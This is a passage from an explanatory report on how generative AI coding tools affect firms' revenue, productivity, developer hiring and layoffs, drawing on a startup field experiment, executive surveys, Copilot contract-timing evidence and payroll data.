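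One of these companies was Gamma, which makes presentation software. A single product manager there used AI to ship features that had previously also required a designer, an engineer and a tester. At Ryz Labs, a founder gave the same product description to several AI coding tools at once, showed users the best result on a call, and had AI rebuild it during that call. FazeShift automated all eight steps of collecting unpaid invoices and left people to deal with the exceptions.

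Kim, Kim and Koning call the difficulty of finding such uses the mapping problem. Founders tend to look for AI uses in the work they are already doing, which may not be the bottleneck.

| Outcome | Startups that saw the case studies, compared with the others |
| --- | --- |
| Uses of AI found | 8.8 instead of 6.1 (44% more) |
| Tasks completed | 12% more |
| Chance of launching a product | 4.7 percentage points higher |
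| Chance of winning paying customers | 11 percentage points (18%) higher |
| Revenue | 1.9 times as much |
| Outside capital sought | 39.5% less (about $220,000) |
| Demand for labour | no change |

The extra tasks were nearly all internal work, such as building products, writing code and making financial models. Founders in the two groups did about the same amount of selling and met investors about as often.

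Both groups had the same tools, so the experiment measures the value of knowing where to use AI. It doesn't measure what a company would gain by buying coding tools for its developers. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports an experiment that did randomise access. Researchers gave some Kenyan business owners an AI adviser based on GPT-4 and found no statistically clear effect on revenue or profit. The owners got general advice and no help with code, so the two results don't conflict. If anything, they suggest that access alone may not be worth much.

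### Most of the gain went to a few startups

The revenue gains were largest among the top tenth of startups. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes one that went from no revenue to $40,000 during the ten-week programme. It had four paying customers and had hired no technical staff.

A few such companies can raise an average a lot. If ten startups earn $1,000 each and one of them then raises its revenue to $10,000, their total revenue rises to $19,000, which is 1.9 times as much as before, although the other nine have gained nothing. The real gains weren't quite that lopsided, since more of the startups in the treated group won paying customers. By Buteau's numbers, the chance of doing so rose from about 61% to 72%. A founder who wants to know what to expect should probably look at that figure first.

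*AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2025), the study plan published before the results were in, lists three main outcomes: the number of AI uses, an index of progress (whether a startup had a product, customers, revenue and investment), and whether the startup was still operating six months later. The amount of revenue was one of several secondary outcomes. Testing many outcomes makes it more likely that one will show a large effect by chance, so the 1.9 figure for revenue deserves somewhat less confidence than the main results. The workshops were due to end on 17 October 2025 and the results paper is dated 30 March 2026, which is too early to know which startups were still operating after six months. Ten weeks of sales also can't show whether customers came back.

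The results on capital and labour are weaker evidence still, because they measure what founders said they wanted. The labour measure was the kinds of skills founders hoped to hire. In a team of four, 12% more work equals about half a person, so a large change in hiring plans would be surprising. The lower demand for capital may partly reflect the lesson itself, since one of the case studies was about Ranger, a software-testing company that had used AI to put off raising money from investors.

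Buteau also reports the researchers' estimate that each additional use of AI raised revenue by 26%. Over 2.7 extra uses, this compounds to 1.87 times the revenue, which is almost exactly the main result expressed per use. The estimate assumes that the case studies raised revenue only by giving founders more uses for AI. But founders also learned how other companies organised their teams and made money, which could have raised revenue without any extra use of AI.

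None of this invalidates the random assignment. The researchers grouped the startups by continent, progress and earlier AI use before randomly dividing them, and only 1.6% stopped reporting. The case studies very likely helped, but the size of the revenue gain is uncertain, and most startups should expect a smaller one than reported.

### What executives report

People at established companies report much smaller effects. The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026, and 37% attributed at least some of their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes (roughly, operating profit) to AI, about the same share as in 2025 (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). Meanwhile, among organisations using AI, the share that had moved beyond trials to using it at scale rose from 38% to 44%.

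The 37% figure could have stayed flat even if some companies gained more from AI, because a company whose gain grew from 1% of EBIT to 4% would count the same in both years. However, the share of respondents who credited AI with at least 5% of EBIT and called its effect significant also stayed flat, at about 6%.

In the same survey, 80% of respondents said AI had made them more productive at work. They may be right even if profits haven't risen, since a company can pass its savings on to customers or staff. Among respondents whose organisations used AI in software engineering, 33% said it had lowered costs there over the past year, and 31% said it had raised revenue. The revenue answers must involve some guesswork, because few software teams have revenue of their own.

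Between November 2025 and January 2026, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). About 69% of the companies used AI, but 89% of executives said it had made no difference to sales per employee over the past three years. On average, executives reported a gain of 0.29% over that period and expected 1.4% over the next three years. Executives at British companies in information and communications, the sector that includes software, reported a gain of 0.8% and expected 2.8%.

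These averages can miss large gains at a few companies. Executives chose from five categories, and Yotzov and colleagues counted every gain above 5% as 7.5%. If one company in 200 had doubled its sales per employee, the true average gain would be about 0.75% instead of 0.29%. Most of the companies also didn't use AI mainly to write software. The most common use was generating text, and the executives used AI for about an hour and a half a week.

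*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) also finds a gap between gains in output and gains in revenue. It surveyed 734 US finance executives near the end of 2025, asking how much AI had changed output per worker and, separately, how much it had changed revenue and employment. At companies with at least 500 employees, executives credited AI with raising output per worker by 2.1% in 2025 but revenue by only 1.0%. They reported almost no change in employment, so the implied gain in revenue per worker was also about 1.0%. At smaller companies, executives credited AI with 1.7% more output per worker and 0.5% more revenue.

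Baslandze and colleagues think the revenue gains are mostly delayed. Across all the companies, the implied gain was 0.6% in 2025, and executives expected 1.8% in 2026, close to the output gain they believed they had already achieved. But the 2026 figure is a forecast. Executives may instead be overrating what AI has done, or workers may be producing more of something customers won't pay extra for.

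Many companies haven't spent enough on AI to expect to earn much more. The median company with fewer than 500 employees planned to spend $357 per employee on AI in 2026, mostly on subscriptions, services and training.

In the same survey, revenue per worker grew about 0.8 percentage points more in 2025 at companies that had invested in AI mainly to improve their products, or to reach or serve customers better, than at other companies. Companies that wanted to cut labour costs had no clear gain. This fits the idea that the added revenue comes from better products. However, these motives explain little of the difference between companies, and a company that is good at inventing products might have grown anyway.

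Some researchers find larger effects. Acharya, Shao and Xu estimate that companies that adopted AI became more productive and more valuable on the stock market, with no significant change in operating costs. Results like these may differ from the survey results partly because the studies and surveys measure different things. *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, a review of the evidence, warns that building AI, using it and impressing investors with it are separate activities, and that data on each can lead to different conclusions.

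### Do the costs come first?

Economists' standard explanation for late returns is that a new technology pays off only after a company has reorganised around it, but the reorganisation costs money from the start. Productivity first falls and later rises above its old level, so its graph looks a bit like a J.

The invented company might spend a tenth of its 100 developers' time for a year on learning the tools and changing how teams work, which would cost $2 million in wages. If the 30% gain came only in the second year, a survey in the first year would show a loss, even though the gain could later save $4.6 million a year.

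The best evidence for such a dip comes from factories. For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the US Census Bureau to survey manufacturers about their AI use in 2017 and 2021, before ChatGPT. Most of this AI was a different technology from ChatGPT, such as software that spots defects in pictures of finished goods. Plants that used one standard deviation more AI, a fairly typical difference between plants, had 1.3% lower total factor productivity on average (output relative to all the labour, capital and materials used).

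A second method gave a loss of about 44%. That estimate applies only to businesses whose decision to adopt AI depended on whether they had people with the right skills, and McElheran and colleagues don't think it describes the average adopter.

As companies adjusted to AI, half-finished goods piled up, companies bought robots and cut staff, and older plants abandoned management practices that had served them well. Abandoning those practices accounts for about half of the older plants' losses. Over the following years, early adopters grew faster on average. Among younger plants, one standard deviation more AI use went with about 2% more growth in output per worker between 2017 and 2021.

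The later gains are overstated because they exclude businesses that didn't survive the dip. We also can't tell from the data when the average adopter broke even. A software company might get through the dip sooner because it has no machines to replace, although its pull requests awaiting review are something like half-finished goods.

For software, McKinsey's *Beyond the copilot* draws on a separate survey of 334 product and engineering leaders from the second quarter of 2026. About 30% said their teams' productivity had fallen. Productivity rose by only about 3% for roughly 80% of engineers and by 55% for the top 20%, an average of 13%. Organisations that redesigned their processes before adding AI were more than twice as likely to report gains above 20% as those that added it to their old processes.

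That agrees with the startup experiment, but these companies weren't randomly assigned to redesign their work. Those that did may simply be better run. McKinsey also sells advice on how to do it. The falls in productivity could be the early part of a J-curve, where productivity drops before it rises, or they could mean that the tools don't suit the work.

People can use the J-curve to explain away any bad year, so it is more useful when someone predicts when the gains will appear, as the finance executives did. If AI raised revenue per worker by about 1.8% in 2026, surveys in early 2027 should show it. McKinsey's figure stayed at 37% over a year in which more organisations came to use AI at scale, which is mildly discouraging.

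The startups in the experiment gained within ten weeks, apparently without much of a dip first. A team of four with few settled routines can reorganise quickly. McElheran and colleagues also found that young firms did better than old ones, so a large company has little reason to expect the same results, at least as quickly.

### Small companies with high revenue

People who expect AI to transform software companies often point to small teams with high revenue. TBPN Digest's *David George on AI-native companies running 5-10x revenue per employee* (2026) summarises an interview with an investor at Andreessen Horowitz. He looked at "AI-native" companies, built around AI from the start, with $100 million to $1 billion in revenue. Their revenue per employee was $500,000 to $5 million, compared with about $400,000 at a typical software company.

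But he counted only companies that had already reached $100 million. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 startups with 20 employees each, ten might reach $100 million in revenue while the other 990 bring in $500,000 each. Those ten would average $5 million in revenue per employee, but the whole group would average about $75,000. Studying only the winners would therefore teach us very little about what AI does for an ordinary startup.

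Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, collected data on 94,789 American startups founded between 2018 and 2021, including the many that never became famous. On average they had 11 employees and annual sales of about $686,000, or roughly $62,000 per employee. The average salary was about $120,000, so the typical company in this group must have been living largely on investors' money. (Sales figures were available for fewer than half of the startups.)

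These companies all started before ChatGPT, so the researchers could check whether its release changed them. They estimated what share of each startup's tasks was exposed to AI, meaning AI could help with or take over those tasks, based on the jobs its employees had just before the release. Then they compared how startups with high and low shares changed after it. A startup whose tasks were all exposed would have made 64% more code contributions on GitHub than one with no exposed tasks. It would also have been 20% more likely to reach the top quarter for sales, and for sales per employee, and would have had about 8% fewer staff.

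No real startup is likely to be at either extreme. The average exposure was 31%, and two startups typically differed by about ten percentage points. For a difference of that size, the estimates imply around 5% more code, a 2% better chance of reaching the top quarter for sales (25.5% instead of 25%, for example) and a little under 1% fewer staff. AI does seem to have helped these companies sell more, but the gain in code was again much larger than any visible gain in sales. A count of companies in the top quarter also doesn't measure how much more they earned.

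Founders also started about 6% more companies in the parts of the economy most exposed to AI. Elena Simintzi, one of the researchers, says in UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Generative AI is changing how startups scale* (2026) that "we can create not more jobs, but more firms".

Comparing AI-native startups with similar ones gives far less dramatic results than the investor's list. *AI-Native Firms* (Kim and Koning, 2026), by two of the researchers behind the 515-startup experiment, found that AI-native companies were 25% smaller than others of the same age in the same industry, yet investors valued them about as highly. The 25% figure comes from nearly 2,900 startups backed by Y Combinator, which invests in very young companies. Across a much broader group of venture-backed startups, the gap was 12%, according to HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?*.

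At equal valuations, a company with 25% fewer employees has 33% more value per employee, and one with 12% fewer has 14% more. This is a useful advantage, but far less than a fivefold or tenfold one. Valuations also differ from revenue because they depend on what investors expect a company to earn eventually, and investors have been keen on anything related to AI.

### Anthropic's code and Anthropic's revenue

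Anthropic has published the most striking coding figures of any company. It disclosed in an October 2026 securities filing, reported by Infobae, that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. If engineers had kept writing as much by hand as in 2024, Claude's share would have been about 98%, so nearly all of the growth must have come from the model.

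Anthropic's revenue has also grown rapidly, but the extra code may not be the cause. The company mostly sells access to Claude, and customers pay for what the model can do, regardless of who wrote the software around it. A better model writes more of the company's own code and also attracts more customers, so code and revenue would rise together even if the extra code added no revenue.

The extra code may well have brought in some revenue. Claude Code is a software product, and engineers who build faster can improve it sooner. Researchers who run more experiments may also reach the next model earlier. The filing's figures can't separate these effects from demand for the model, and useful features certainly needn't have grown 45-fold just because the amount of code did.

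Anthropic is also an unusual user of its own tools. Its engineers can probably use its models at cost, and may get new ones before anyone else. A company that sells hotel-booking software and uses Claude just as heavily would be a much better test, because its customers would be paying for the software.

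## Do companies hire or keep fewer developers after adopting AI?

By 2026, few companies could show much extra revenue from AI, but they could still benefit by employing fewer developers. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment at companies that adopted coding tools. However, a change should appear in hiring first, because a large company can hire far fewer people for a year and still have nearly the same headcount.

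### Contract dates as a natural experiment

*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) provides the best evidence on hiring. It tracks 5,414 companies from January 2021 to June 2025. These companies employ 45 million people worldwide, including 38% of all programmers in the United States, and all already kept their code on GitHub when Copilot for large companies went on sale in January 2023. The study uses GitHub's records of which companies bought Copilot and when. Its employment figures come from Revelio Labs, which compiles them from public LinkedIn profiles and job adverts. Dillon works at Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

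Companies that bought Copilot had hired much faster in 2021, and slowed down more in 2022, than companies that never bought it. In a simple comparison before and after ChatGPT's release, the buyers' hiring of technical workers fell 10.1% relative to the other companies, yet their technical headcount ended up 6.7% higher. Both results mostly reflect the after-effects of the 2021 boom, so neither is good evidence of whether AI creates or destroys jobs.

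Raymond and Dillon avoided this problem by using the dates of contract reviews. At a large company, lawyers, security staff and buyers have to approve a new tool before developers can install it. They already meet to review the company's GitHub contract, so that is an easy time to add Copilot. GitHub and its customers had set the review dates before Copilot for large companies existed, often based on the month the customer first signed up years earlier. A company with a review in February 2023 therefore tended to get Copilot sooner than one with a review in November, for a reason unrelated to its hiring plans.

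A year after their review, companies were about 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than companies still waiting for theirs. They were also hiring an estimated 7.6% fewer technical workers, a group that includes developers, testers, and data, security and infrastructure engineers.

That 7.6% is an average over all the reviewed companies, but the review changed the decision to buy Copilot at only about one in five. The others would have bought it by then anyway, or still hadn't bought it. If reviews affect hiring only through Copilot, the entire fall must have happened at that fifth of companies, and dividing 7.6% by 0.2 gives a fall of 38% there. Raymond and Dillon divide logarithms instead, which works better for large changes, and get 34% from monthly data and 29%, their headline result, from quarterly data. Before Copilot, the average company hired about 55 technical workers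 a quarter. The estimates imply about 51 after a review, and 39 at a company that adopted Copilot because of the review.

The 95% confidence interval for the 7.6% runs from almost nothing to about 14%, and the interval for the 29% runs from a fall of 61% to a rise of 9%. So we can be fairly confident that hiring fell after reviews, but much less confident about the size of Copilot's effect. The 29% also may not apply to companies that bought Copilot without waiting for a review.

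The method would fail if companies cut hiring at the same reviews for some other reason, such as an annual budget. Raymond and Dillon found no fall in technical hiring after reviews held before Copilot's launch. Companies also didn't hire fewer accountants after the later reviews, which makes a general hiring freeze unlikely. The fall in technical hiring began only about five months after a review and grew as companies rolled out their Copilot licences, whereas a budget cut would probably have reduced hiring sooner.

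### Fewer hires, but no more departures

Technical workers didn't leave these companies noticeably faster. Separations were 2.9% higher a year after a review, which could easily be chance, and the data rule out an increase of more than about 12%. Technical headcount was 1.6% lower, also within the margin of error.

Slower hiring would produce a fall of about that size. The average company had 823 technical workers and hired nearly 18 a month. Cutting hiring by 7.6% means 1.35 fewer hires a month, or 16 a year, which is 2% of the technical staff. Companies also had 14% fewer technical jobs open, and filling them took no longer than before, so they seem to have wanted fewer people rather than had trouble finding them.

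The hypothetical company with 100 developers replaces the 12 who leave each year. If it hired 29% fewer people, it would replace eight or nine of them and end the year with 96 or 97 developers. At that pace, it would take more than six years to get down to 77, the number it needs if productivity rises 30% and sales stay the same. We therefore can't tell from the Copilot results whether companies will eventually use most of the gain to reduce their staffs. The results do suggest that companies that shrink this way will do it slowly, and that the people who lose out will be those they would otherwise have hired.

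### Why junior developers lose out

Most of those people are junior developers. Raymond and Dillon used an AI model to estimate, from job descriptions written before Copilot's launch, how much of each role consisted of writing, testing and fixing code. The estimates were 47% for software engineers and 5% for design engineers, who mostly work on hardware. Hiring fell among juniors in code-heavy roles, but it didn't fall clearly more in code-heavy roles as a whole or among juniors as a whole.

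| Hiring at companies that adopted Copilot because of a review | Estimated change after a year |
| --- | --- |
| Junior software engineers | about 40% fewer |
| Experienced software engineers | no clear change |
| Systems and infrastructure engineers | no clear change |
| Share of junior technical hires going into code-heavy roles | from 72% to 52% |

A finding of "no clear change" doesn't rule out a fall in hiring. The best estimate for experienced software engineers is about 15% fewer hires, but it is so imprecise that the true change could well be zero.

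Companies became choosier about the experienced engineers they hired. After a review, new hires had finished their bachelor's degrees an average of 1.3 years earlier than the people companies would have hired without one, and the share with a master's or doctorate was 4.7 percentage points higher. Companies also hired about 13% fewer experienced engineers from outside, but the number of these jobs they filled internally didn't clearly change.

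Juniors can lose out even though AI helped beginners most in several experiments, because a beginner who works faster isn't necessarily worth hiring if a senior colleague can get the same work from the tool. Raymond and Dillon note that junior developers often write well-defined pieces of code that someone else checks. Experienced developers also design systems and are responsible for the result. In the hotel example, a senior developer who has decided what should happen when one card fails could once have given the coding to a junior colleague. With Copilot, she may finish it herself in less time than it would take to explain the task.

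The data end in June 2025, before coding agents were common in large companies. Copilot mainly offered autocomplete and a chat window during the study, and Anthropic didn't launch its business version of Claude Code until August 2025. Agents can take over whole tasks, so they may reduce hiring further or start to affect experienced developers. Hiring could also recover, because managers decide whom to hire partly based on what they expect AI to do. If they expected too much, they will need more juniors than they hired. Raymond and Dillon can't separate the effect of those expectations from the effect of gains companies had already made.

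### Young workers in payroll data

Newer data cover the whole workforce but don't show which companies adopted AI. In the August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. They followed a fixed set of companies, with 3.5 to 5 million employees in total, from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, with software developers in the most exposed group.

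They found no economy-wide job losses from AI. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment at these companies grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the group of occupations most exposed to AI.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment has fallen by 11% since November 2022 in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grown by 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, up from a 15% gap in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap. As in the Copilot study, the difference came from hiring. Young workers in the most exposed jobs didn't leave any faster than those in the least exposed ones.

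The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which updates its figures monthly, reported in October 2026 that employment had fallen sharply among developers aged 22 to 25, fallen modestly in the next-youngest groups and grown among older developers. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, puts the fall in the youngest group at nearly 20% since 2024. Other reports measure the fall from late 2022, which would make it more gradual.

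Total developer employment could still reach a record because the youngest group is small. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of all employees in the lab's sample in November 2022. If they made up the same share of developers, losing a fifth of them would reduce the total by about 1.5%, which a little growth among older developers would offset.

Base pay for developers aged 22 to 25 grew somewhat faster than for older developers after ChatGPT's release, although the difference later shrank. If companies simply wanted fewer young developers, we might expect their pay to lag. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that companies may have cut back mostly on lower-paid engineers, which would raise the average for those who remained, or that fewer young people were available to hire. The payroll figures for young developers could therefore partly reflect a change in supply as well as demand.

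### What else could explain the fall?

Companies had several reasons unrelated to AI to hire fewer developers after 2022. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, which made expansion more expensive. Technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. A change in US tax law also stopped companies from deducting the full cost of software development in the year they paid for it, which could raise their tax bill for that year. Companies that had learned to manage remote teams could also hire abroad more easily.

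Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested most of these explanations by comparing young workers in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. Before any adjustment, employment growth in the two groups differed by 18 percentage points. The Copilot study's design addresses several of the explanations, because companies that had completed their reviews faced the same economic conditions as those that had not.

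| Rival explanation | Payroll study of young workers | Copilot study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interest rates | Gap stays at 18 points after allowing for how strongly rates affect each occupation | Both groups faced the same rates |
| Pandemic overhiring | Gap went well beyond a return to the level of 2018–2019 | Allowing for different trends by company size and industry barely changes the result |
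| Tax rule | Gap remains without technology companies, and without computer jobs | The rule didn't depend on review dates |
| Remote work and offshoring | Gap is 15 points after allowing for remote work | No sign of a shift to India, but the estimate is very imprecise |
| Worse schooling during the pandemic | Gap halves to 9 points after allowing for education | Both groups recruited from the same graduates |

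The payroll tests are of limited help in explaining why companies hired fewer young developers. The gap for young workers is almost unchanged when computer jobs are left out, so a slump in technology hiring can't explain the whole pattern. But that result excludes developers, so overhiring or the tax rule could still explain much of the fall among them, while something else held back young customer service workers.

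The test for interest rates also has a weakness. It relies on how occupations responded to rate changes before 2020, mostly through industries that make goods, and software companies may have reacted differently in 2022. According to a policy brief from the Stanford research institute SIEPR, two new papers find that hiring in exposed occupations began to fall after the Federal Reserve raised rates, before ChatGPT existed. Raymond and Dillon find the same timing at the companies they study, where technical hiring started to drop in March 2022, ten months before Copilot for large companies went on sale.

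AI models were also weak in 2022, so they are unlikely to have replaced many people right away. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab says that, with the fullest set of controls, the fall in employment in AI-exposed occupations becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and that other causes probably explain the earlier declines. The gap has kept widening since then, which is harder to explain by interest rates because they stabilised and then fell.

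Education is the most serious problem for the payroll study. Exposed jobs tend to require a degree, and pandemic schooling may have left recent graduates less prepared. But language models are especially good at textbook knowledge, so controlling for education may remove part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the estimates with and without the control as a range, here 9 to 18 points, and say they are describing a pattern, not measuring what AI caused.

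The gap is also much smaller in the American Community Survey, a large national government survey. There, the most exposed young workers fell behind the least exposed by 2.2 percentage points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13.2 points in the ADP data. Most of the discrepancy comes from education, health care and public administration. In professional, information and financial services, where many developers work, the gap is nearly the same in both sources, at 21 and 23 points.

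### Do the cuts happen where companies use AI?

If AI caused these changes, they should be larger in companies and industries that use more of it. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) summarises studies that disagree on whether they are. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same pattern by age in Denmark, but it was unrelated to whether a worker's employer encouraged the use of AI. In the United States, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at companies that adopted AI, compared with those that didn't, while senior employment hardly changed.

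*Execution and Evaluation* (2026) tests whether occupations that consist mainly of carrying out tasks, rather than judging the results, shrank more in industries that already used a lot of AI before 2022. They didn't, at least when industries are narrowly defined, and the result is the same with data on later adoption. This is evidence against the simplest account, that AI replaces routine work wherever companies adopt it. But AI from before 2022 was mostly a different technology, and an industry average can hide a fall in employment in one occupation or age group.

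Raymond and Dillon's design is better suited to this question because they know when each company bought the tool, and the contract dates provide a reason for the timing that is unrelated to growth. Average technical hiring at their companies fell by 29% between 2022 and 2024, from 55.3 to 39.2 people a quarter, and they estimate how much of that fall Copilot could explain. The estimate is 10% if the average effect of a review applies to every company, 19% if the larger effect applies only to the kind of company that adopted because of a review, and 51% if that larger effect applies to every company that adopted Copilot.

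The last assumption is a strong one, because enthusiastic early buyers may have used Copilot to expand. Or they may have cut more than the others, so 51% isn't a firm upper limit. On these estimates, though, about half of the slump or more had causes other than Copilot. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom would probably have caused much of the drop in developer hiring since 2022 even without AI.

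This evidence doesn't show what happened to the juniors who weren't hired. Some may have found work at smaller companies or in related jobs, in which case total employment fell by less than hiring at these large companies. Total employment could have fallen by more if the companies that adopted Copilot took customers from rivals that then had to cut staff.

### Companies that spend more on AI and grow

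Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) report in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* that companies that spent heavily on AI increased their headcount by about 10% after adopting it, and their entry-level headcount by 12%. Companies that spent little showed no significant change. The study covered 21,559 US companies and combined Revelio's employment data with AI spending records from Ramp, which provides company cards and bill-payment software. Ramp announced the results under the title *Companies hire more after AI adoption*.

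The companies chose how much to spend on AI, and a growing company has more reason to spend. Suppose a company with 50 employees raises money from investors, hires five more people, and buys AI subscriptions for everyone. It will appear in the data as a heavy adopter that grew by 10%, even if it would have hired all five without AI. The lack of growth among light spenders doesn't show that AI caused the heavy spenders' growth either, since companies that aren't expanding may also limit their spending on subscriptions.

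"Heavy" spending was also modest. According to PYMNTS's *AI Adoption Fuels Hiring, Not Layoffs, New Data Shows*, heavy adopters spent an average of $33.67 per employee per month in their first three months, and light adopters $2.78. At the higher rate, a company with 100 employees would spend about $40,000 a year. If it then hired ten more people at $100,000 each, it would add $1 million in wages, 25 times its AI spending. It seems likely that much of the growth was already under way, though AI could in principle bring in enough business to pay for the new hires, and companies may have spent more on AI later.

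In the Copilot study, this problem changed the estimate. When Raymond and Dillon compared each company before and after it bought Copilot, adoption was associated with 1.8% more technical workers. When they used the review dates instead, the estimate became a 1.6% fall, too small to distinguish from zero. The same problem affects comparisons of very large companies. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds that technology companies with advanced AI use have more employees, and suggests the reason is that larger companies adopt more AI. It also finds no large-scale fall in headcount so far.

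Both sets of results may be right about the companies they cover. The Ramp study counts all employees, so a company could hire salespeople and support staff while hiring fewer developers. Raymond and Dillon studied old, large companies, with an average age of 47 years and more than 8,000 employees. They say smaller or younger companies might respond to cheaper software by building more and hiring more. The Ramp result is consistent with this, but to test it we would need something like the contract dates for small companies.

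Executives mostly expect small cuts. In a survey by the Atlanta Fed (2026) and other central banks, US executives reported little effect on employment so far but expected AI to lower headcount by 1.2% over the next three years and raise productivity by 2.25%. With the formula from the first section, those two numbers imply about 1% more output. So executives expect to use a little over half of the productivity gain to employ fewer people and the rest to produce more. The survey covers all kinds of work, though, and a software company might divide its gain very differently.

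### Job openings in late 2026

Data on job openings are more recent than the employment studies and give a mixed picture of demand for developers. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) uses data from TrueUp, which tracks openings at more than 9,000 technology companies worldwide. Engineering openings grew by 29% in 2024 and 15% in 2025, but by only 2.5% in the year to November 2026, and there were fewer in November than in March. Openings for product managers, who decide what a product should do and which features to build first, were at their highest in nearly four years.

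Listings on the job site Indeed look healthier. Tech Times UK reports that US listings for software developers rose by almost 15% from late February 2025 to October 2026, while listings for all jobs fell by 7%. Developer listings were still 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level. Senior roles accounted for 71% of the growth between May 2025 and May 2026, which fits the evidence that companies have cut back mainly on juniors.

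The two sources don't necessarily conflict. Indeed carries adverts from all kinds of employers, so banks and manufacturers may be looking for more developers while demand from technology companies has levelled off. The sources also cover different periods, and much of the growth in Indeed's adverts may have come before TrueUp's openings stalled.

Not every job opening leads to a hire. Rachitsky's other source, Live Data Technologies, tracks job changes and finds that US companies hired about 113,000 software engineers between May 2025 and April 2026, less than half of the 239,000 they hired in 2022. The number has fallen every year since 2022, though the drop looks worse because that year came at the end of a hiring boom. Developer employment could still grow during this time because fewer people left their jobs. In the ADP data, both hiring and separation rates have fallen since 2022 in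 all age groups, so companies have had fewer vacancies to fill.

Since January 2024, engineering openings worldwide have risen by 44%, while hiring in the United States has fallen by 17%. Rachitsky concludes that good engineers are getting harder to find, but companies may be filling more of the jobs outside the United States. Some may also be advertising jobs they are in no hurry to fill. Raymond and Dillon found no increase in the time it took to fill technical jobs after a Copilot review, though their data end in June 2025.

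Openings for product managers have grown by 56% since the start of 2023, compared with 43% for engineers. We would expect this if faster coding made deciding what to build the bottleneck. If the hotel-booking company can build features twice as fast, it needs somebody to work out which ones hotels will pay for. But actual hiring of product managers hasn't grown. It has only held up better than hiring for the other main product roles. Product managers' share of hires rose from 16% in 2021 to 21% in 2026, largely because companies hired fewer people for the other roles.

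## What do layoffs blamed on AI show?

Layoffs attract more public attention than a company's decision to stop hiring junior developers. Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 US layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026 (Lichtenberg, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, 2026). The total covers all occupations, so developers account for only part of it.

Companies blamed AI for an average of about 5,000 layoffs a month over 42 months. US employers laid off 1.6 million people, or 1% of their employees, in September 2026, according to Lichtenberg's *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (2026). If other months were similar, companies blamed AI for about 0.3% of layoffs.

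Goldman counts a job only if the company announced layoffs and named AI as the reason. The count leaves out vacancies companies never advertise and teams that shrink as people quit. Using a separate model, Goldman estimated in June that AI was reducing employment in the affected industries by a net 11,000 jobs a month, more than twice the average number of layoffs in the count. So the count misses many lost jobs, and probably includes some layoffs that would have happened without AI.

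### Big swings from month to month

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tallies announced job cuts each month, along with the reasons employers give. The totals below come from Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, and the November figure for AI comes from 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026).

| Month in 2026 | Announced cuts | Cuts blamed on AI | Share |
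| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| October | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |

The monthly swings in layoffs blamed on AI probably reflect which large companies announced cuts and how they chose to explain them, since AI didn't get worse over the summer and then recover in November.

The November jump also has little to do with software. Technology companies announced 6,949 cuts that month for all reasons combined, so at least two-thirds of the cuts blamed on AI came from other industries. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, pointed to insurers and makers of consumer products, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Procter & Gamble, for example, plans to use automation to cut 20% to 30% of its product-supply staff by 2030, so a company can announce a cut years before the jobs disappear.

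### What "because of AI" can mean

A company that blames AI for layoffs may have already automated the work, or it may only expect to soon. Or it may need the money, either to invest in AI or because shareholders want higher profits.

These motives affect output differently. If the hypothetical company with 100 developers has already become 30% more productive, it can dismiss 23 of them and still make as much software as before. If it dismisses them before productivity rises, it makes 23% less. If productivity then rises by only 10%, the remaining 77 developers still make 15% less than the original 100 did.

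Companies often seem to cut jobs before AI is ready to do the work. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a *Harvard Business Review* survey of over 1,000 executives worldwide, in which 21% had made large staff reductions in anticipation of AI and another 39% small or moderate ones. Only 2% had made large reductions because of AI they were already using. J. P. Gownder, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, says that nine out of ten companies preparing AI-related layoffs have no mature, tested AI application ready to take over the work.

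The survey counts executives, not jobs, so it can't show what share of layoffs came too early. It would also be surprising if 60% of companies had laid people off in anticipation of AI while the US layoff rate stayed historically low. Some executives may have meant that they left positions unfilled. But the gap between 21% and 2% is wide enough that many large cuts were probably based on what executives expected AI to do later.

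Narayanan and Kapoor warn that a company that cuts jobs expecting AI to do the work may have to rehire. They cite Klarna, a payments company that reversed course on AI in 2025.

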